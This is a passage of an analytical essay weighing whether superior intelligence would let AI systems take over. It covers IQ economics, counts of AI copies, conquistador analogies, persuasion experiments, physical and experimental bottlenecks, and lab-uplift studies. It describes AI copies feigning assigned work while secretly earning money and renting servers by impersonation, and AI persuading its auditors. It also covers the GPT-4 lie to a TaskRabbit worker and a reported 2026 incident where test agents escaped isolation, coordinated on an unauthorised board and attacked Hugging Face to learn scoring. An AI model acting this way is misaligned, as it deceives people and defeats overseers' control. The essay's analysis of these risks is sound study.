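As evidence, Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that intelligence seems to matter much more to countries than to individuals. Jones calls this the "paradox of IQ". According to the World Economic Forum's *Why your nation's IQ matters more than your own* (2015), one extra IQ point predicts about 1% more income within a country, while one extra point in the national average predicts about 6% more income per person across countries.

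Jones (2011), in *National IQ and National Productivity*, describes the same gap using a difference of 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation. Within a country, people who score 15 points higher earn about 15% more, perhaps less, while countries whose average score is 15 points higher are 150% more productive. In 2007 Tarmo Strenze combined studies that had followed people for years and found a correlation of about 0.2 between test scores and later income, so the scores accounted for around 4% of the variation in income. Correlations between countries' average scores and national income are usually between 0.6 and 0.8.

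Jones attributes the gap to benefits that spill over to other people. He cites evidence that people with high scores tend to save more, cooperate more in experimental games and favour market-friendly policies. They also make O-ring production possible, where one worker's mistake can ruin the whole product (the name comes from the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*). Patel's example of a spillover is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, acquired an empire.

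Critics have attacked the national IQ figures, most of which come from the psychologist Richard Lynn. Jones himself says that some of Lynn's data come from large representative samples and some only from typical classrooms that happened to be available. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African IQ studies in 2010 and found that Lynn had chosen among them unsystematically. They estimated an average IQ of about 80 for sub-Saharan Africa, compared with Lynn's estimates of below 70, and doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe.

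Even with perfect data, the relationship could exist because wealth raises test scores. Jones argued in an earlier paper that this explains little of it. But in his 2011 article he reviews studies that link lower scores to lead, arsenic and poor nutrition, which are more common in poor countries. He also notes that average scores in developed countries have risen by two or three points a decade, and that researchers disagree about whether people have really become more intelligent.

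Averages conceal individual luck, so national averages can correlate strongly even when the underlying traits correlate weakly in individuals. The high national correlations are therefore not evidence of spillovers. The increase from 1% to 6% per point is stronger evidence, because averaging out luck would not make the effect of a point larger. Either intelligence benefits other people a great deal, or something else makes countries both richer and better at tests. In *IQ in the Production Function*, Jones and Schneider (2010) estimated that the direct effect of intelligence on workers' own productivity explains only about a sixth of global inequality in log income. Whatever explains the rest, these studies are not good evidence that an intelligent individual gains power over others.

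If Jones is right, a large number of capable AIs could transform an economy. But they would not necessarily control it, since in his account the benefits of intelligence go mostly to people other than the intelligent ones.

### Why the top of one ranking is not the top of another

Patel's remark about physicists is weaker evidence than it seems. A person with an IQ of 70 would have almost no chance of becoming president, so intelligence must matter somewhat. It could matter a great deal without making the most intelligent people the most powerful.

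Suppose that intelligence and power both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of $r$ between them. The most powerful of eight billion people should be about 6.4 standard deviations above the average in power. That person's expected IQ is then

$$100 + 15 \times r \times 6.4$$

If the correlation $r$ between intelligence and power is 0.5, which is strong by the standards of social science, the most powerful person has an expected IQ of 148, and more than five million people score higher. If $r$ is 0.2, that person's expected IQ is about 119, and some 800 million people score higher.

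Data on business leaders look more like the weaker correlation. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) used the tests that the Swedish military gave to young men, and found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, an IQ of about 114. But male managers who had a better combination of traits than that chief executive and did not get such a job outnumbered the chief executives of large companies by more than a hundred to one. So intelligence helps people reach the top, but it is far from enough.

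A defender of the animal comparisons can object that differences among people are tiny next to the difference between people and a superintelligence. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that human differences aren't always tiny. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 rating points, and that between amateur play and random moves at perhaps 400 to 2,800. But much of the human range in chess comes from practice, so it may be weak evidence about differences in intelligence. Evidence from chess players and Swedish chief executives also can't settle what would happen far outside the human range.

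### What people grant and withhold

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, lists things besides intelligence that bring power: money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and not being discriminated against. The argument for AI takeover assumes that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh advantages in all of these, and she knows of no reason to believe that. She distinguishes the claim that whoever has more control now will tend to gain an even larger share from the claim that the more intelligent party will gain even if its rival starts with more control. If an AI starts with no property, votes or legal rights, the takeover argument depends on the second claim.

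She finds little sign that intelligence brings authority over people. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn’t a major force in the world", though its members would presumably like more influence. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

Grace also thinks people confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. So we should not expect a machine somewhat more intelligent than one person to produce better weapons than a hundred thousand people can. She allows for exceptions where progress depends on the single best mind. For example, an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could outdo all of humanity by solving a mathematics problem that no person can solve.

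An AI that did useful work would not necessarily gain anything from it, because its owners would collect the money and its customers would get the results. People might also prefer a less capable human for sensitive jobs, because they can't check what an AI is aiming at. Grace concedes that AI will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could find such a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

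She rewrites the usual argument with corporations in place of AI to show that it proves too much. Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power, and can do things no individual could. Yet most people do not expect them to end humanity. One answer she considers is that corporations are made up of people, who can restrain them to some extent. That answer makes Patel's automated firms look less reassuring than he may have intended. A firm without employees has nobody to refuse an order, go on strike or call a journalist. Shareholders and courts would still have legal authority over it, but they might depend on other AIs to find out what it was doing.

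Adam Elkus's 2023 New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* attacks stories in which a disembodied AI takes over by bribing, blackmailing and manipulating people. Elkus borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction, in which information proves false, machines break, and other people don't do what the plan requires. His main example is Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a small circle and needed his secret services to report how Ukrainians would react. Informants, spies and senior officers each told the next person up what they wanted to hear, and Putin went to war expecting little resistance. Elkus concludes that even a dictator cannot simply get his way.

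He adds that people are good at cheating machines. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, colluded to make the companies' pricing software raise fares. He admits that none of this rules out an AI takeover.

The example of Putin supports a weaker conclusion than the one Elkus draws. Putin's subordinates misled him partly because they feared him, and an AI that gathered its own information or relied on copies of itself might avoid this problem. Putin also stayed in power after badly misjudging a war, so friction can limit what a ruler achieves without taking away his authority. Friction is more dangerous to someone still trying to gain authority, because a single accomplice who goes to the police can end the attempt. An AI that depended on human accomplices would have this problem at the start, when it was weakest.

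### Counting the copies

A commenter on Patel's essay argues that people need authority because they have to combine many different minds. A physicist may be hopeless with people, and a president may know no physics, so someone has to bring them together and give orders. The commenter adds that an AI could have both kinds of ability and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that share a goal.

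The 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is by Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thinks AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, if there were enough copies of it, and he estimates how many there could be.

1. Around 2036, a company trains the first AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.
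2. The training takes $10^{30}$ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic.
3. Running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second.
4. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for $10^{30} / 10^{14} = 10^{16}$ seconds, which is about 300 million years.
5. Equivalently, it could run about 300 million copies for a year each.

That would be around 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at five billion. He expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and multiply into the billions.

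The training figure now looks very large. It is 2,000 times the roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations that xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. If the amount used for Grok 4 were enough to produce Karnofsky's remote worker, step 4 would give about 160,000 copies for a year instead of 300 million. This method therefore predicts fewer copies at first if AI reaches human level sooner.

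But a company can use far more computers than it needed for one training run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated that OpenAI could devote about $10^{25}$ operations a day to running models. By Karnofsky's figure for the computation each copy needs, that would be enough to run 1.2 million copies around the clock.

Epoch AI preferred to count tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. It estimated that GPT-5 produced 19 trillion a day. A person thinking for eight hours uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. On a set of software tasks, however, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day, which suggests 2.4 million to 24 million workers. By combining the methods, Epoch AI reached a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90%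 interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could only do tasks that AI could already do, so they weren't equivalent to 7 million employees.

Forecasts for the next few years are mostly in the millions too, but with much faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computers. *Counting AGIs* quotes a higher estimate from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought there might be the equivalent of 100 million people. All of these are guesses by people who expect rapid progress. Still, Karnofsky's point that the first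 human-level AI would soon be a large population has held up better than his number.

His assumption that the copies would work together against people is more doubtful, and he deliberately postpones the question of why they would. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each had a few leading models, about ten minds would decide almost everything, however many copies there were. If copies share values, they need less of the trust and authority that hold human organisations together. They would also share weaknesses, so a company that caught one copy scheming would have reason to suspect all the others.

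The copies would begin on computers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky thinks they could get around this by pretending to do their assigned work, earning money secretly, and recruiting human allies to rent property and servers for them. He adds that they may not always need allies, since an AI could rent servers by impersonating a customer, or sign a contract digitally and wire the money. Even then, somebody would have to be willing to deal with the AI or be fooled by it.

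### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses history to argue that a small group can take over a much larger society without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants and collected tribute from millions of people. That November the emperor Moctezuma received Cortés as a guest. Cortés took him hostage and gave orders through him for several months. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. Cortés returned in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many from the rival state of Tlaxcala, and captured the city after a siege of nearly three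 months.

In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, with an Inca army of tens of thousands nearby. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother. The war followed the deaths of the previous emperor and his chosen heir, probably from smallpox, which had spread ahead of the Spaniards.

Kokotajlo attributes these conquests to the Spaniards' better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean. Pizarro also had Cortés's example to copy. Kokotajlo does not think weapons can explain the conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment and training to 500 local warriors and left, he doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country better.

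Kokotajlo describes an advantage in experience and does not suppose that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. He assumes that superior intelligence could do for an AI what experience did for Cortés. That is possible, and an AI would also have read every published account of a conquest. But these cases can't confirm that intelligence would have this effect, just as a modern army defeating a medieval one wouldn't confirm it.

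Critics reply that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo answers that even if disease removed 90% of an empire's strength, a force that seemed to beat an opponent 10,000 times its size still beat one 1,000 times its size. The critics think this underestimates the damage, because a society that loses nine people in ten also loses its commanders and its ability to organise. By many estimates, Mexico's population did fall by about 90%, but that took around a century, and the epidemic of 1520 killed a much smaller share.

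The order of events in Mexico partly supports both sides. Cortés gained control of Moctezuma before smallpox arrived, so disease can't explain that. But he lost Tenochtitlan within eight months and took it permanently only after the epidemic. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo, who hadn't yet read much of the history, predicted that disease had helped Pizarro mainly by thinning the Inca armies and starting the civil war. He has since read several histories and says his overall opinion hasn't changed.

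He also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Disease gave the Portuguese no advantage there. However, they held ports rather than inland empires, and Albuquerque's attack on Aden failed in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to rival traders.

Local people made up well over nine tenths of the army that took Tenochtitlan. They had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and many historians see the war as partly a revolt that the Spaniards joined and eventually took over. This fits Patel's claim that power comes from getting people to collaborate. It also shows that a few outsiders can quickly get that collaboration when a society is already divided, and that their allies may not foresee who will rule them afterwards. An AI could offer similar help to one side in a human conflict,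 and neither side would have to regard it as a ruler until people could no longer manage without it.

Famous conquests are a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The evidence for Spanish cunning also comes largely from Spaniards. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, points out that they wrote their letters and memoirs to make the conquest look like a just war, and a commander who wanted rewards from his king had good reason to emphasise his own cleverness.

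Another difference matters more for AI. The Aztecs could kill Cortés's men, but they could not reach Spain, where more men, horses and ships came from. An AI's computers and power supply would be in the territory of the people it was trying to overthrow.

### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion is the part of social power that researchers have tested most directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and released the first results in June 2026. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a human or one of six AI models, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

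The human persuaders had experience and a financial incentive to do well. The best laypeople had come through a four-round tournament of 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations. The top prize in each of these groups was £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in participants' views, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
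|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but this could have been chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

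The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It sent replies of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell the two apart.

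These results count against Patel's suggestion that progress on tasks like coding leaves AI without the skills that bring power, since general-purpose models beat people who had trained for years in argument. But they don't show that the AI understood people better than the debaters did. At human speed it was only as good as a well-prepared expert, while the comparison with ants would predict a much larger advantage.

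The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. Participants were giving away small sums they had just received, so the result may not apply to voting or to large donations.

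Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that.

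Changing someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points does not amount to having authority over them. A person with authority doesn't have to win each argument. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter in a laboratory coat told participants to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks, and used only a few stock phrases when they hesitated. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the highest voltage. When someone who appeared to be an ordinary participant gave the orders, only 20% did. Critics have questioned how many participants believed the shocks were real, but the difference suggests that the role mattered more than the words. An employer or a government might give an AI such a role, and the AI would then have to do much less persuading.

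An AI might also need to persuade only a few people, such as those who decide whether to give it more access. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI with the wrong aims could sway its auditors, but they didn't test this. Auditors would be harder to persuade than paid survey participants, because they know they are dealing with an AI and can ask a colleague to check its claims. They can also limit the AI to short, slow replies, which was enough to remove the tested AI's advantage over the coached debaters.

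## Whether thinking is enough to control the physical world

An AI that talked an auditor into giving it more access would still have to use that access. Transfer also includes the claim that greater intelligence would let an AI build, repair and destroy things in the physical world, even though it starts without a body.

### Cats, emus and beetles

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk in Zagreb in which the web developer Maciej Cegłowski made fun of the idea that a superintelligence could take over. He asked his audience to picture Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get a cat into a carrier. Even if Hawking had spent his whole career studying cats, he couldn't have made an unwilling cat go in. In a second version, Einstein, who Cegłowski says was burly, tries the same thing. He can grab the cat, but his genius doesn't help him hold it,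 and the cat can fight back. The third example adds weapons and organisation. Australian soldiers set out to massacre emus with machine guns in the 1930s, but the emus scattered and survived.

The Hawking example is meant to isolate intelligence without a body, but it also leaves Hawking alone with a cat that shares no language with him. The real Hawking had assistants and could have asked one of them to pick up the cat. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, argues that an AI could likewise hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. MIRI adds that people are easier than cats to influence through text, because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning.

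The emu campaign was smaller than Cegłowski makes it sound. In late 1932, Major G. P. W. Meredith took two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds to the wheat farms of Western Australia, where about 20,000 emus were eating the crops. By his own count, they killed 986 birds. Bounties worked much better, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. The better plan helped, but it still needed many people with rifles.

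MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that the more intelligent side learns from repeated encounters. One of its examples is rats, which people used to fight with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and birth control. The other is a gene that spreads through a mosquito population and could wipe out the species. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a gene of this kind to eliminate caged mosquitoes within 11 generations. By the end of 2025 nobody had released one in the wild, and Burkina Faso had shut down a project that was preparing for a trial. Years after the idea was ready, people still hadn't finished testing it or agreed to use it.

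In the essay *Why AGI Will Not directly lead to the destruction...*, Rowan Callahan reverses the insect comparison. He describes a person standing naked in the sun, hands bound to a pole, as flesh-eating beetles climb up from the ground. The person knows exactly what the beetles are and what spray would have stopped them, but stamps on only a few before dying. Callahan expects a disembodied superintelligence to be just as helpless, because he thinks power comes from threats of violence in the real world.

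This is the clearest of the four examples because the prisoner has complete knowledge and almost no ability to act. It shows that knowledge is useless to someone who can't act on it, which few people would deny. But it assumes that an AI would be in that position, which is the point in question. The example also requires another human to have tied up the prisoner, since beetles can't tie knots. With AI, the people who restrain it are the ones in danger, and they can hear what it offers them.

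### What a data centre needs

The more serious objection is about industry. Milton Mueller's article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. One assumption he disputes is that superior calculation would turn into physical power.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* for the magazine Noema after the May 2023 statement on extinction. They say that when one species has driven another extinct, it has competed for resources, hunted the other species or changed the environment. They argue that AI does none of these at present. It doesn't compete with people for energy, metals and chips, because people supply it with all three. An AI could decide that humans were superfluous only if machines had taken over mining,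 shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centre construction, internet cable laying and the supply chains connecting them. Until then, it would need people much as people need the plants that make their oxygen.

Advanced chips alone require thousands of suppliers and years of preparation. The Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, buys from about 5,000 suppliers. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, even though it had built such factories before and had the American government's support.

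Computers also break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 processors, or about one every three hours. It traced most of them to hardware. Software restarted the training almost every time with little help from staff, but people still have to replace failed processors and make the new ones.

Cegłowski makes a related point with *Gilligan's Island*, an American comedy series about castaways who cannot build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. He adds that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on an island, they would need centuries to make microchips again. MIRI answers that each machine in a server farm could be an Einstein, and that all of them could share whatever one of them learned. That would solve a shortage of minds, but a thousand Einsteins on the island would still have no chip factory.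 A better answer is that if people let an AI have a telephone and a bank account, it would be more like the person in the field than like a castaway.

Richards and colleagues conclude that AI and humans are far more likely to cooperate than compete. They also see each step towards a fully automated economy as a checkpoint where people could intervene. They argue that robots are not improving as fast as software, which anyone can copy almost instantly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, when more than three billion people had jobs. Most of those robots repeat a few movements in one place.

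This argument is strong against a sudden takeover but weaker against a slow one, because it describes what AI needs now. Competing companies and governments have good reasons to automate mines, ports and factories, and each decision may look like an ordinary way to save money. Together, these decisions could allow AI to do without people, even if nobody chose that outcome. A checkpoint helps only if someone recognises it and is willing to accept the losses from stopping there.

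An AI's dependence on people also makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. An AI that understood that it needed people would have a reason to cooperate while that was true, whatever its aims. Years of helpfulness would then be weak evidence of how it would behave once it had its own power stations.

### What only experiments can show

Callahan also argues that research depends on experiments, which thinking cannot replace. Particle physicists need bigger accelerators to learn more about the basic laws of nature, and medical researchers need many patients. Manhattan Project scientists ran many small tests before they built a bomb, and the results often surprised them. He applies the same reasoning to manipulation. An AI that sent fraudulent emails would have to wait for replies to learn which wording worked, and by then spam filters and governments might have detected the fraud.

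Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would need very little data. In a 2008 essay, *That Alien Message*, he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as one hypothesis by the third frame. Three frames could not show that the theory was right, because Newton's theory predicts the same fall to any precision a webcam can measure.

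The history of general relativity supports both sides of the argument. Einstein finished the theory in 1915, and it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859, so a better thinker might have learned much more from existing data. But the theory also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight twice as much as a calculation from Newton's theory suggested. Astronomers could not check this until the eclipse of 1919, and greater intelligence would not have made the eclipse happen sooner.

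AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is a more recent case. It predicts the shape of a protein in minutes or hours, while laboratory work could take months or years. Callahan mentions AlphaFold as the kind of rare, lucky discovery that nobody can plan, but it also shows that thinking can replace a large amount of laboratory work. This was possible because DeepMind could train it on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent half a century working out. An AI might find other fields where the data are already good enough, but nobody knows how many there are.

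### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the step in a process that limits the whole, however fast the other steps become. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made an argument about the limits of faster computing that works for any project. Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction $p$ of a project's time, that physical work takes up the rest, and that the two cannot overlap. If thinking becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

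$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

As $s$ grows, the term $p/s$ shrinks towards zero. If thinking becomes instant, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

If thinking took no time, a project that is 10% thinking would go about 1.1 times as fast, one that is half thinking would go twice as fast, and one that is 90% thinking would go ten times as fast. Most of the gain also comes early. When thinking is half the work, making it ten times faster makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and making it instant raises that only to 2.

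This calculation holds the physical work fixed, but better thinking could reduce it. Imagine a 100-week project with 50 weeks of thinking and five experiments that take ten weeks each, one after another. Instant thinking cuts it to 50 weeks. If the AI also designs a single experiment that settles what the five were meant to settle, the project takes ten weeks and the speed-up is tenfold. When only a fraction $f$ of the physical work remains, the formula becomes

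$$\frac{1}{f(1-p)}$$

| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is instant | Speed-up if physical work also falls to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 5.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 50 times |

In a mostly physical project, a better plan matters far more than faster thinking. Someone could also run the five experiments at the same time, which requires five sets of equipment but no extra intelligence. The project can take less than ten weeks only if the remaining experiment runs faster. Cells take time to divide and concrete takes time to set, although a clever planner might find a faster-growing cell or avoid using concrete.

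Nobody has measured $p$ or $f$ for a project like taking over the world, so we can't use the formulas to calculate how fast an AI would be. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He named slow experiments and missing data among the reasons it wouldn't go faster. A tenfold speed-up is much less than the comparisons with insects suggest, but it would still be a large advantage over any opponent without it.

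### Hands in a laboratory

If an AI worked through hired people, much would depend on how well they could turn its advice into physical results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

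Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the three core tasks, the study's main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though that difference could have been due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they failed. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

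So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A very large benefit is unlikely given the results, but a modest one is still quite possible.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That fits the view that some manual skills are easier to show than to describe. An AI that can make videos or watch through a camera might teach them better. The AI models also made obvious mistakes about which materials to use, and newer models may make fewer. A trial with 2026 models would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one. An AI with money could pay trained technicians, so it would have little reason to rely on beginners.

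An AI might eventually do without technicians for some work. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues replied the following year that none of the compounds was really new. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger project, in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40%. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures. Both laboratories automate repetitive steps in buildings that people equipped, which is far short of an AI equipping a building itself.

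### Writing software and releasing it

Writing software involves almost no physical work, so one might expect AI to speed it up enormously. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task unsupervised.

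| Measure | With all the AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code and released 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, let $A$ be the AI's output and $H$ the human effort, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight for illustration. The combined output is then

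$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling $A$ raises $Y$ by 21%. Increasing $A$ without limit raises $Y$ by only 26%, because the fixed amount of human effort constrains $Y$.

Demirer and colleagues didn't assign the tools at random, so the developers who adopted them may have differed from the others in ways that the matching missed. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use. Quartz (2026) adds that code written today may come out months later, so delay could explain part of the gap. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports an estimate that app releases in the first quarter of 2026 were 60% higher than a year before, but advises caution about such figures. Demirer and colleagues also saw a sharp rise in new iPhone apps. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not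 rise in any of the four app marketplaces they examined.

The study is good evidence that human steps can slow down even work that is almost entirely thinking. Its implications for an AI that wanted to seize power are less clear. Such an AI would not submit its code for review, so this bottleneck might disappear, but its mistakes would then go uncorrected, and a mistake could expose it. It also would not need customers, whose limited attention may explain why the extra apps found so few users.

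### Acting through people and machines

MIRI's main reply to the objection that thinking alone can't control the physical world is that an internet connection is enough in a modern economy. With one, an AI could trade shares, make phone calls, hire freelancers or permanent staff, rent computers and copy itself onto them. Human managers already run mines and shipping lines this way, without doing the physical work themselves. The millions of AI copies Karnofsky describes could do the same if they had money and people were willing to deal with them.

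An AI has already got a person to do a small task for it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside testers examined whether it could act on its own. In one exercise, it asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. The worker then solved the puzzle. The testers helped GPT-4 a good deal, and a worker who agrees to a two-minute job has no reason to ask what it is for. Someone hired to build a factory without being told its purpose would ask more questions, and so would banks, inspectors and neighbours.

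In his 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could avoid factories by emailing orders for biological parts to commercial laboratories and working up from those parts to its own machinery. This would get around nearly everything on Richards and colleagues' list. But the AI's designs would have to work after very few trials, and Callahan thinks progress in this field depends on experiments. Nobody has shown whether such machinery is possible.

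An AI could also act on the physical world through existing machines, since computers already control many of them. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which showed that software can do physical damage at a distance. Engineers went to the substations and restored the supply by hand within about six hours. The recovery depended on people who could operate the equipment without the software, and fewer people will be able to as more of it becomes automatic.

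### The July 2026 incident

The best recent evidence of what AI agents can reach by themselves is an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

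Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test was scored. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the outside review covered only 7 to 13 July.

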